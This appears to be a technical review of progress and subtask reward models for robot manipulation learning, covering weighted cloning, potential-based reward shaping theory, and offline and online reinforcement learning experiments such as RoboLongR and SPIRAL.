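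Weighting by SARM2 did no better than equal weights on the car and slightly worse on the aeroplane. Both reward models had learned from 100 labelled recordings per task. On the aeroplane, SARM2's typical error in progress was 0.46 subtasks, against 0.26 for Grana. Even Grana's error is about 75 times the change per frame that gives a human action full weight. The method can therefore work only if errors in neighbouring frames largely cancel when their estimates are subtracted. A constant error cancels completely, so an estimate that is always half a subtask too high still gives perfect weights. Errors that vary from frame to frame make the weights nearly random, even if the estimate is right on average. Comparing frames 0.83 seconds apart, as RA-BC does, makes the weights less sensitive to this variation.

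### What 12 trials can establish

Each success rate in the assembly experiments comes from 12 trials, so the gap between 33% and 42% is the difference between four successes and five. That isn't evidence that SARM2's weights hurt performance, but it doesn't suggest that they helped either.

The favourable results are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 43% to 95% for nine successes out of 12, and 21% to 79% for six out of 12. If weighting made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 40% of the time. Against a baseline of six out of 12, only a perfect score would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

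The four comparisons between Grana and equal weights are more persuasive together. All four favour Grana, which succeeded in 31 of 48 trials, against 21 of 48 for equal weights. A gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the trials were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the second round builds on the first.

By the same calculation, SARM weighting clearly beat the duration filter on crumpled T-shirts, where a result of eight against zero would occur by chance about once in 700 experiments. When the shirts started flat, its lead of ten to seven could easily be luck. SARM's lead over ReWiND on crumpled shirts, eight to three, falls between these cases, with about a 10% probability of occurring by chance.

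More trials would narrow these ranges only for the particular policies tested. Retraining the same policy can give a different result, and neither team reports repeating its training runs. Yu and colleagues also saw success vary between 20% and 60% with data quality alone, and found that some changes to the algorithm helped with poor data but not with good data. A method that selects the better actions should likewise help most when the recordings vary in quality, as the 200 hours of T-shirt folding did.

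### An advantage without subtasks

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP, a method developed at Physical Intelligence that estimates the quality of an action without dividing the task into subtasks. People judge only whether each attempt succeeded. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt also ends with a large penalty. A neural network called a value function learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The system rescales these values to lie between −1 and 0.

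The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function predicted:

advantage = rewards over the next n steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts 600 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps further along than predicted. If the robot hovers for those 50 steps and the prediction stays at 600, the advantage is −50, whereas a plain difference in progress would be zero.

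RECAP compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, instead of using the advantage as a weight. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given the matching label. When the robot runs, the input always includes the positive label, to prompt the policy for the kind of action that went better than expected. RECAP also gives the positive label to every correction by a human expert, on the assumption that the expert is right.

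Training combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts, and engineers can repeat the cycle. On the harder laundry task and on making espresso, adding the robot's attempts to the training data more than doubled successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the harder laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised successful runs per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, which counted a shirt as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up, the policy reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts.

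Amin and colleagues also tested advantage-weighted regression, a close relative of RA-BC that multiplies each action's imitation error by a weight based on its advantage. Trained on the same robot data, the weighted policy had a reasonable success rate on T-shirts and shorts but was much slower than RECAP's. They argue that weighting discards much of the data, while a label lets the policy learn from bad actions too. However, the weighted policy started from a model without RECAP's earlier training on advantage labels, so the comparison isn't only between weights and labels. The experiment also didn't test RA-BC itself, which uses a different weighting rule and progress estimates based on subtasks.

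### Do subtasks add anything?

RECAP's results show that a robot can improve on long tasks without subtask labels in its value function, although its policy does name the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before choosing an action. *ARM*, which labels only the direction of progress, reports 99.4% success on towel folding. The robots, tasks and amounts of data differ from those in the SARM and Grana experiments, so neither result shows that subtasks are useless. RECAP's starting policy had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and each further round added hundreds of attempts, whereas Cao and colleagues added 12.

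Subtask labels may help most when there are few attempts to learn from. A value function trained on outcomes needs many successes and failures to learn which moments mattered. Subtask labels provide part of that information in advance, but recordings have to be marked for each new task. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches at different amounts of data.

Yu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison with RECAP. They argue that a value function without subtasks gives ambiguous estimates when similar images occur at different points in a task, and that subtracting one noisy estimate from another adds to the noise. Their model takes as input two images and a hand-marked label for the current subtask, and directly predicts how far the robot advanced between the images. T-shirt folding had two subtasks, flattening and folding, and a longer task of retrieving and sorting clothes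 had four.

The baseline was the paper's own version of RECAP, which predicts progress instead of steps to success. It estimates progress from one frame and subtracts that estimate from the one 50 steps later. The model with subtasks gave smoother estimates and better policies, with fewer retries on the longer task. However, the two systems differ both in their use of subtasks and in how they predict the advantage, so either change could explain the improvement. Smoothness is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that always predicted the same advantage would be perfectly smooth. Because the baseline changed what RECAP predicts, its weaker results may not carry over to the original.

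A cleaner test would train the same reward model with and without subtasks, then use each version to weight the same recordings. Cao and colleagues did the first half of this test on the aeroplane task and found that using subtasks lowered the prediction error. They didn't train policies with the two versions, so the effect of the lower error on the robot's success rate is unknown.

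## When does a progress reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A robot that practises for reward can go beyond recorded actions and adopt any behaviour that earns a higher return, including behaviour that nobody wanted. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, met this problem with a simulated bicycle that had to learn to balance and then to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing none on the part that led away.

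Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal gives 100. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row. A forward move then gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. After 200 moves it has gained 100, the same as the reward for reaching the goal, and it can continue indefinitely.

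Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this. Going forward and then back now loses 2 in total, as it did before the bonus was added. In effect, the four positions have values of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each move adds the new position's value minus the old one's to the rider's reward. The bonuses minus the deductions therefore total 9 when the rider gets from the first position to the fourth, whatever route it takes.

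### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. A designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds this amount to the task's own reward at every step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With potential-based shaping, a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds even if the potential is a bad guide to the task, because the proof does not depend on the potential's quality.

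To see why, add up the shaping terms over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, discounting each term as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later state except the last, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

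If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the attempt ends, the first term is zero as long as the designer gives every terminal state a potential of zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀).

The policy doesn't affect s₀, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount. If Φ(s₀) is 0.4, returns of 5 and 3 become 4.6 and 2.6. The gap is still 2, which is why, as Klassen notes, near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. The sum can also start at a state in the middle of an attempt, so the ranking of actions stays the same there too. Chance events don't change this, because the terms cancel along every possible attempt and therefore also on average.

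The result has a forerunner. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus proved something similar in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary without further assumptions about the task. For any added reward that doesn't have this form, some task exists in which it makes the wrong behaviour optimal. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a penalty for throwing the object across the room doesn't change the best way to store it in a drawer, because the best policy never throws it. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is safe in every task.

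*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends the theorem by describing every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who knows one task well can therefore make changes that the potential form doesn't allow. A team building a general reward model for unfamiliar tasks and robots lacks that knowledge, so the potential form is the safe choice.

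A reasonable milestone bonus can easily change the best behaviour. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that language models wrote for simulated tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. They point out that a policy can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but that the bonus can still change which route the policy takes. Suppose the door is already unlocked, and fetching the key delays success from step 20 to step 22. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the discounted value of a success reward of 1 by less than 0.02, so a bonus of 0.2 for fetching the key makes the unnecessary detour optimal.

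### A potential built from subgoals

Ng and colleagues described how to build a potential for a task with ordered parts. In their example, which Klassen reproduces, a learner on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and every move costs 1. If it has collected n flags, and t is an estimate of the number of moves that the task takes, the potential is

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

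With t = 50, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after the first flag and −5 after the fourth. It approximates the negative of the number of moves remaining, and the 0.5 assumes that the learner is halfway through the current part. The formula is equivalent to t × (progress − 1), where progress is (n + 0.5)/5. This progress term matches the formula Cao and colleagues use for whole-task progress in Grana, (k + p)/K, with local progress p fixed at one half. Subtask progress has therefore been used as a potential since the theorem was introduced.

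The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which is the highest expected return any policy can achieve from there. With that potential, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. Nobody knows these values before training, but a progress score can approximate them. When every step has a reward of −1, the optimal value is the negative of the expected number of remaining steps. SARM gives each subtask a share of the progress score based on its average duration, which should approximate this value better than equal shares when some subtasks take much longer than others.

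#### Zero potential at the end

A progress score is usually 1 when the task is complete, but the proof requires a potential of 0 when an attempt ends, so the designer has to replace the score with 0 on the last step. A robot that finishes from a progress of 0.95 then receives −0.95 from the shaping term and 1 for success. The negative term only takes back credit that the robot received on the way, so it does not penalise finishing. A robot that breaks a part at 0.95 and ends the attempt there also receives −0.95, but no reward for success.

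Without the override, the attempt keeps the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on how and when it ended. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that ruins the task by breaking the part at step 5, with its progress at 0.8, keeps 0.9⁵ × 0.8 = 0.47. A robot that succeeds at step 20 gets only 0.26, including its success reward and leftover term, so breaking the part early would be the better policy.

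The same rule applies to a fixed time limit. In the version of the theorem in *Reward Shaping*, the final step subtracts the potential of whatever state the attempt has reached.

### Three rewards from one progress score

A designer who has a progress score Φ can turn it into a reward in several ways. Chen, Cao and colleagues use the score itself in RoboLongR, a choice that *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls direct reward shaping. Cao and colleagues base their reward on the plain difference between successive scores. Tan and colleagues, who built Robo-Dopamine, add potential-based shaping to a reward of 1 for success. The rewards differ most clearly when a robot stands still at a progress of 0.8 with a discount factor of 0.99:

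| Reward | Formula | Reward for standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Score itself | Φ(next) | 0.8 |
| Plain difference | Φ(next) − Φ(current) | 0 |
| Success reward plus potential-based shaping | success + γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | −0.008 |

The small penalty in the last row gradually cancels the reward for reaching 0.8. If the robot waits forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.8.

#### Loitering

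Suppose an attempt ends when the robot succeeds or after 500 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the score itself is the reward, a robot that loiters at 0.8 until time runs out earns

0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 79

A robot that finishes at step 50 earns at most (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 39, which requires a score of 1 at every step. A designer would have to add a success bonus of more than 65 to make finishing the better choice in this case. The general reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts and delayed endings.

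Here, the robot collects more reward by staying at 0.8 than by finishing, because the reward stops once it succeeds. If it kept receiving a score of 1 until step 500 after finishing, then finishing from 0.8 would always yield more reward than staying there.

The other two rewards correctly give the robot that finishes a higher return than the one that loiters. Suppose both robots' progress jumps from 0 to 0.8 on the first step, and one of them completes the task at step 50. With plain differences, the robot that loiters earns 0.80 and the one that finishes earns 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.99⁴⁹ = 0.92. With a success reward and potential-based shaping, they earn 0 and 0.61, respectively.

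#### An early dead end

Plain differences in progress fail in a different situation. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and progress starts at 0. On path A, progress jumps to 0.8 on the first step, but the robot then gets stuck and never gets further. On path B, progress rises to 0.1 on the first step and stays there until the robot finishes the task at step 10.

| Reward | Path A (stuck at 0.8) | Path B (finishes) |
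|---|---|---|
| Score itself | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain difference | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Success reward plus potential-based shaping | 0 | 0.39 |

If the reward is the plain difference in progress, path A, the dead end, gives 0.8 on the first step and nothing afterwards. Path B gives 0.1 on the first step and 0.9 on the tenth, which discounting reduces to 0.9 × 0.9⁹ = 0.35. Path A therefore has the higher return, 0.8 compared with 0.45, because its progress comes earlier.

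With potential-based shaping, path A earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the first step and loses 0.08 on every later one. The discounted losses also sum to 0.72, so path A's total is zero. The shaping terms on path B cancel too, leaving only the success reward, which is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 after discounting.

Adding a success reward of 1 to the plain differences only partly fixes the problem. It raises path B's return to 0.84, just above path A's 0.80. But if the robot needs 11 steps instead of 10 on path B, its return falls to 0.76, and path A, the dead end, again has the higher return. A larger success reward would widen the margin, but the designer would have to base its size on the longest acceptable delay. Potential-based shaping ranks the two paths correctly at any delay. Without discounting, the problem disappears, because the plain differences then total 0.8 for path A and 1 for path B.

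### The "semantic trap"

Tan and colleagues reject plain differences because of what they call a semantic trap. Their argument starts from a correct piece of algebra. A plain difference is the potential-based term plus a small payment for the score itself:

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The bracketed terms add up to a constant, so a robot that maximises discounted plain differences also maximises the discounted sum of its scores. Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot will seek out a state with high progress and stay there, collecting reward at each step, instead of completing the task.

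Path A shows that the concern is justified, because early progress at a dead end can outweigh a later success. But the conclusion about stagnation goes too far, because plain differences do not by themselves make stopping short better than finishing from the same state. In the sum that Tan and colleagues derive, a completed task keeps counting as 1 at every later step, so a robot that stays at 0.8 adds 0.8 per step and one that finishes adds 1. In the reward the robot actually receives, standing still earns nothing and finishing earns 0.2, discounted for the delay. The problem of robots collecting reward by waiting arises when the score itself is the reward and attempts end on success.

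Two complications can still make it better for the robot to stop before finishing. One arises when the robot must temporarily lose progress to finish. Suppose a robot folding a T-shirt has reached a progress value of 0.8 but has to undo a bad fold, which takes it back to 0.5, before it can complete the task. It loses 0.3 now and gains 0.5 later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later gain is worth less than the loss if it comes more than 50 steps afterwards (under two seconds at 30 steps per second), so the robot would earn more reward by leaving the bad fold alone.

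The other complication is risk, which Tan and colleagues do mention. Suppose an attempt to finish from 0.8 succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise ruins the task for good, returning progress to 0. The expected change is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.10, so with plain differences the robot should not try. This holds even without discounting, because plain differences reward expected final progress, which is 0.8 if the robot stops and 0.7 if it tries. Someone who values only a finished shirt would want the robot to try. A success reward with potential-based shaping also favours trying, because trying has a 70% chance of earning the success reward and stopping has none.

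In an ablation by Tan and colleagues, removing potential-based shaping reduced average success on three real tasks from 85.0% to 41.3%, and robots stalled in states that were "good enough". Robots could stall like this because finishing is risky or because the task requires setbacks, so the result is stronger evidence for their choice of reward than for their explanation of it.

### What the guarantee requires

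The theorem relates a shaped reward to the task's own reward, so the designer still has to supply the task reward. If the designer uses potential-based shaping alone, the shaping terms cancel and every policy earns −Φ(s₀). Every policy is then optimal, including one that never moves the robot.

When there is a success reward, the guarantee is only as good as the success signal. Tan and colleagues wanted their robots to learn without constant human supervision, so their system declares success when estimated progress reaches 0.95. The same estimate therefore supplies both the potential and the success reward. Any error in the potential cancels out, but a false estimate of 0.95 earns the robot a full success reward. What the theorem preserves in this case is the best policy for reaching an estimate of 0.95, which may differ from the best policy for completing the task. (The next sections but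 one describe policies that took advantage of such errors.)

#### A potential that depends on the past

The theorem also assumes that the potential depends only on the current state. In the grid with flags, Ng and colleagues included the number of collected flags in the state, because the learner's position alone doesn't determine its progress. Robot progress scores often depend on past events that aren't included in the state. Tan and colleagues average three estimates, one of which builds on the estimate from the previous step, so two robots in identical situations can have different scores if they got there by different routes.

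The shaping terms still cancel over a whole attempt, because each score is added once and subtracted once, so they don't change the ranking of complete attempts. But they can bias learners that estimate a value for each action in each state, as many reinforcement learning methods do. Suppose the robot sees an open drawer but can't see inside it, and the progress score remembers whether the object went in. The score is 2/3 if it did and 1/3 if it didn't. If the robot has mostly tried closing the drawer in the first case and searching for the object in the second, shaping subtracts about 2/3 from the learned value of closing and 1/3 from that of searching. This lowers the value of closing by about 1/3 relative to searching, regardless of what the two actions achieve. Giving the policy the same memory as the reward model removes this bias.

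#### A potential that changes during training

Teams often retrain a reward model while the policy is learning. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives a changing potential if the shaping term has the form

F = γΦ′(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ is the potential at the time when the robot arrived in the current state and Φ′ is the potential when it arrives in the next one. The value credited on arrival must be the same as the value subtracted on departure. Suppose an update during an attempt raises the score of the robot's current state from 0.5 to 0.7. If the last step credited 0.5 and the next one subtracts 0.7, a loss of 0.2 never cancels, and its size depends on where the robot happened to be at the time of the update. A team can avoid this by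 updating the model only between attempts and recalculating all stored rewards with the new version.

A potential that scores actions as well as states can change which policy is best. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning such a potential from arbitrary advice while the policy trains, and claimed that starting it at zero would leave the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this claim is false. From any moment onwards, the shaping terms add up to minus the current potential of the action the learner chooses. This sum is zero at the start of training, but once the potential has changed, it differs between actions and can alter their ranking.

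The flaw went unnoticed because the original experiments had tested only good advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down on a grid whose goal was in the bottom right corner. Behboudian and colleagues worked out a correction that restores the guarantee, but good advice then no longer made learning faster. They instead recommend biasing the policy towards the advice at first and gradually reducing the bias to zero. A progress score that depends only on the state avoids this problem, because all the actions available in a state share the same potential.

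### No promise of faster learning

Preserving the best policy doesn't mean that a learner will find it sooner. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping affects Q-learning during training. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated return, or Q-value, for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state.

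Wiewiora compares two learners that each keep a table of Q-values. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each of its Q-values starts higher by the potential of the state. Given the same experience, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts. For example, suppose the first learner's Q-values all start at zero, and the robot moves from a state with potential 0.1 to one with potential 0.8, with a task reward of 0 and γ = 0.9. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, so its temporal-difference error is 0.62. The second learner receives no reward, but its Q-values for the two states start at 0.1 and 0.8, so its error is also 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62.

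| | With shaping | With raised starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 | 0 |
| γ × best next Q-value | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Current Q-value | 0 | 0.1 |
| Error to correct | 0.62 | 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62 |

The Q-values in the two tables therefore always differ by the state's potential. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. Wiewiora proves that both learners have the same probability of choosing each action under the usual selection rules, which depend only on the differences between Q-values.

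A progress potential is thus a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. A good guess speeds up learning, but a bad one can take many steps to correct. In the dead-end example, the learner initially rates the state at 0.8 well above the one at 0.1. If γ is 0.99, the dead end has only one action, and each correction moves a Q-value halfway to its target, then every step spent there lowers its value by only 0.5%, and halving the value takes about 140 steps. The learner will eventually prefer path B, as the theorem guarantees, but a real robot's training may end before then.

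Guesses that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora cites results showing that when a learner has to find a goal and its starting values are below the true ones, the search time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and no randomness in the task, the time grows only polynomially. He therefore warns that a poorly chosen potential can slow learning.

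The equivalence is exact when values are stored in a table, and Wiewiora extends it to several related methods. Robot policies that learn from camera images use neural networks instead, where correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still have a benefit of its own when states are continuous, because a designer can supply a potential that the learner's own representation couldn't express.

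### Does a rising potential prevent exploitation?

*IG-RFT* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for improving robot policies with demonstrations and human corrections, makes the stronger claim that the "continuous monotonically increasing potential function" in its subtask reward "prevents reward hacking". The potential depends on t/T, the current step divided by the length of the attempt, and rises smoothly around the end of each subtask by an amount that reflects the subtask's importance. At each step, the robot receives the undiscounted difference between successive values of the potential, plus an equal share of a success reward if the attempt succeeds.

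The theorem allows any function of the state as the potential, so the potential does not have to rise all the time. A potential that always rises is also not enough to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. In the bicycle example, the reward was the increase in total distance ridden towards the goal, which never falls, and the rider could keep increasing it forever by going in circles.

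The reward in IG-RFT avoids this because its potential has a fixed range and there is no discounting. The differences in potential add up to the final value minus the initial one, so going in circles can't increase the total. A potential that fell between the same two endpoints would give the same protection. The theorem for potentials that depend only on the state doesn't apply directly, because the elapsed fraction t/T isn't a function of the state, as the T-shirt recordings showed.

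The potential also keeps rising with time when the robot drops a screw and picks it up again, so the robot is never penalised for the drop. The formula doesn't protect against errors in its inputs either. A VLM supplies the subtask information for the demonstrations, and if it marks the end of screw insertion while the screw is still on the table, the reward for that subtask goes to the wrong actions.

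## Does reinforcement learning with progress rewards work on long tasks?

Even when a progress reward leaves the best policy unchanged, a robot may not learn a policy close to it in the few hundred attempts a laboratory can run. In most experiments so far, robots trained with progress rewards have outperformed those trained with a sparse reward, often by a wide margin, but they still fail more than half the time on many long tasks.

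### Recordings and new attempts

Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy on a fixed set of recorded rollouts, without moving the robot. A reward model scores the rollouts, an algorithm estimates which recorded actions led to the most reward, and training shifts the policy towards those actions. Most offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because the data don't show what other actions would have done. In online reinforcement learning, the policy makes a batch of attempts, the reward model scores them, and training updates the policy before the next batch.

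Reward errors matter more in online learning than in offline learning. Suppose a reward model gives a high score for closing an empty drawer. If the robot does this in one of 50 recorded rollouts, offline learning overvalues about 2% of its data, and if it never does, the error has little effect. Online, a robot that closes an empty drawer by accident earns a high reward, so each update can make the mistake more common in the next batch. The policy also reaches states unlike those in the reward model's training recordings, where the reward estimates are least reliable. But online learning also lets the robot discover actions that nobody recorded, and researchers can use its failures to find and correct the reward error.

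*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), an early system with subtask rewards, learned online in simulation. It trained a separate classifier for each subtask to distinguish attempts that completed the subtask from attempts that didn't. The reward was the number of completed subtasks plus a bounded score from the current subtask's classifier, so the reward per step was always higher in a later subtask than in an earlier one. Mu, Liu and Su then reused the classifiers to train policies on new objects, in three families of simulated tasks with more than 1,000 variants. The reused rewards improved learning and on some tasks matched rewards written by engineers. But *DrS* got the current subtask from the simulator, whereas a real robot has to work it out from its cameras.

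### Offline learning on two short tasks

Cao and colleagues tested offline learning with their Grana model on star insertion, which has one subtask, and on moving a tube from a box to a rack, which has three. The reward model had seen no labelled recordings of either task. For each run of 20 actions, the reward was the discounted sum of the changes in estimated progress P:

r = Σⱼ γʲ × [P(t + j + 1) − P(t + j)], for j from 0 to 19, with γ = 0.997

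Success earned no separate reward. The training data were 50 rollouts of a cloned policy on the star task and 45 on the tube task. Implicit Q-learning estimated each action's advantage from the rewards, and behaviour proximal policy optimisation used these advantages to update the policy in limited steps. Every reward model in the comparison scored the same rollouts and used the same formula.

| Task | Grana | Best competing reward |
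|---|---|---|
| Star insertion | 65.0% (13 of 20) | 50.0% (10 of 20) |
| Tube transfer | 66.7% (8 of 12) | 41.7% (5 of 12) |

Both gaps could easily be due to chance. If the choice of reward made no difference, a gap at least as large as the first would appear about half the time, and one at least as large as the second about 40% of the time. Combining subtasks can't explain the first gap, because star insertion has only one subtask. Cao and colleagues also report that, across four reward models, lower error on 50 unfamiliar tasks went with higher or equal success on these two tasks. That is a reason to try the most accurate model first, but a comparison of only four models is weak evidence that accuracy caused the success.

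The assemblies that last several minutes used weighted cloning instead of reinforcement learning, along with planning while the robot worked in the case of a toy tractor. When estimated progress stalled, or the estimated subtask skipped ahead, a second model generated four possible action sequences and a short predicted video of each. The robot carried out the sequence whose last predicted frame had the highest estimated progress. It completed nine of ten tractors with this planning and two of ten without it. A wrong estimate can still lead the robot to choose a poor action, but the error can't accumulate through training because planning doesn't change the policy.

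### Online learning on 18 simulated tasks

Chen, Cao and colleagues trained RoboLongR's reward model on 20 demonstrations of each of 88 RLBench tasks and on 4,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. For each of 18 long tasks that the reward model had not seen, they first trained a policy to imitate 20 demonstrations. They then trained it for 200,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The reward at every step was the progress score itself, with no bonus for success.

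The main baseline was ReWiND, whose reward model doesn't use subtasks. Its reward was designed to guide a policy first offline and then online. In this comparison, ReWiND's reward model learned from the same source recordings as RoboLongR, and its reward was used to train the same cloned policies. Another baseline used RoboLongR's network but learned to predict the current subtask, with a monotonicity penalty whenever its estimate moved back to an earlier subtask.

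Nine of the tasks have steps in a mostly fixed order, such as opening a dishwasher before removing a plate. The other nine allow more freedom, such as placing groceries in a cupboard in any order. The table shows average success over three training runs per task, with 50 trials each.

| Training | Fixed order | Flexible order | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 8.2% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
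| Sparse reward | 7.1% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Subtask prediction with monotonicity penalty | 20.9% | About 19% | 20.1% |
| ReWiND | 23.6% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| RoboLongR | 37.8% | 25.9% | 31.8% |

ReWiND nearly tripled the success of the cloned policies, so a progress reward can help on long tasks even if the reward model is trained without subtask labels. The policies in every row of the table did use labels for coarse phases such as reaching and grasping. RoboLongR beat ReWiND on all 18 tasks, with a much larger lead on those where order matters. Its training on wrongly ordered recordings may explain the larger lead, but those tasks also require different movements from the rest.

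Rewarding partial progress helped on two of the hardest tasks, building a block pyramid and stacking chairs. The cloned policies never succeeded at either in 150 trials of each, and training on a sparse reward left both success rates at zero. Training with ReWiND's reward raised success to 10.0% on the pyramid and 8.7% on the chairs, while RoboLongR's reward raised it to 22.7% and 23.3%.

Policies trained with RoboLongR's reward did better than those trained with ReWiND's, even though RoboLongR's progress estimates on correct demonstrations were slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.023 against 0.021. RoboLongR was much better at recognizing when segments were out of order. When Chen, Cao and colleagues paired each demonstration with a version whose segments were out of order, RoboLongR scored the correct one higher in 90% of pairs and ReWiND in 55%.

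RoboLongR also used the simulator's report of whether each attempt had succeeded, which ReWiND didn't. When failed attempts repeatedly received high scores, RoboLongR retrained its reward model to score them lower, while ReWiND's reward stayed fixed. This feedback probably explains only part of the lead, because the subtask-prediction competitor received the same corrections and still reached only 20.1%, and RoboLongR stayed ahead of ReWiND even without the corrections.

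On a real arm, both systems started from ten demonstrations per task and had 120 training attempts. A person judged ten trials per task from video without knowing which system was running.

| Task | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Store an object in a drawer | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wipe a board | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Stack three cups and put them in a basket | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Build an arch from two supports and a top piece | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
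| Total | 10 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

If the trials are independent, a difference this large in the total would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. No single task has enough trials to rule out chance. The published comparison also has no real-arm results for the cloned policies or a sparse reward, so it doesn't show how much either system improved on its starting point.

### SPIRAL: repeated rounds of practice

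Chen, Zheng and colleagues used their SARM2 reward model in a loop called SPIRAL, which they tested on folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. The shorts policy started from 20 hours of unfiltered demonstrations and the whiteboard policy from 10 hours. The loop has four stages:

1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Improve it offline, using SARM2 to score the same demonstrations.
3. Collect about 100 rollouts of the cloned policy, have a person label them, and adapt SARM2 to them.
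4. Let the newest policy make 50 to 100 attempts, score them with the adapted model, update the policy and repeat.

The labelling in the third stage happens only once. A person divides each rollout into segments, marks each as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, and gives a final progress value. Labelling 100 rollouts took two to three hours. Chen, Zheng and colleagues chose the weakest policy's rollouts because they contain the widest range of failures. After the labelling, a person only resets the scene and watches for danger.

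SPIRAL leaves the large cloned policy unchanged. It trains a small network that adds a correction to the proposed actions, with a penalty that keeps the corrections small. At each decision, the system draws four proposals, corrects them and executes the one with the highest predicted return. This design limits how far a bad reward can pull the robot from the demonstrations, but also what the robot can learn. Chen, Zheng and colleagues say such corrections can't repair a policy that pursues the wrong goal or divides the task incorrectly.

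The return combines a reward from SARM2 at every step with a reward for success. The SARM2 reward is based on the model's estimate of the time remaining as a share of the whole attempt. The paper gives no formula for turning that estimate into a reward, but it assigns zero reward to segments marked as adjustment, which suggests that the reward follows changes in progress. The success reward is discounted by 0.9995 per step. At 30 steps a second, it is multiplied by 0.41 if success is one minute away and by 0.17 if success is two minutes away, so it favours quick attempts.

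| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 44 |
| Weighted cloning with SARM2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Offline learning, sparse reward | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Offline learning, SARM2 and success | 7 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| Three further rounds, sparse reward | 7 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Three further rounds, Robometer | 10 | 5 | 13 | 28 |
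| Three further rounds, SARM2 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 38 |
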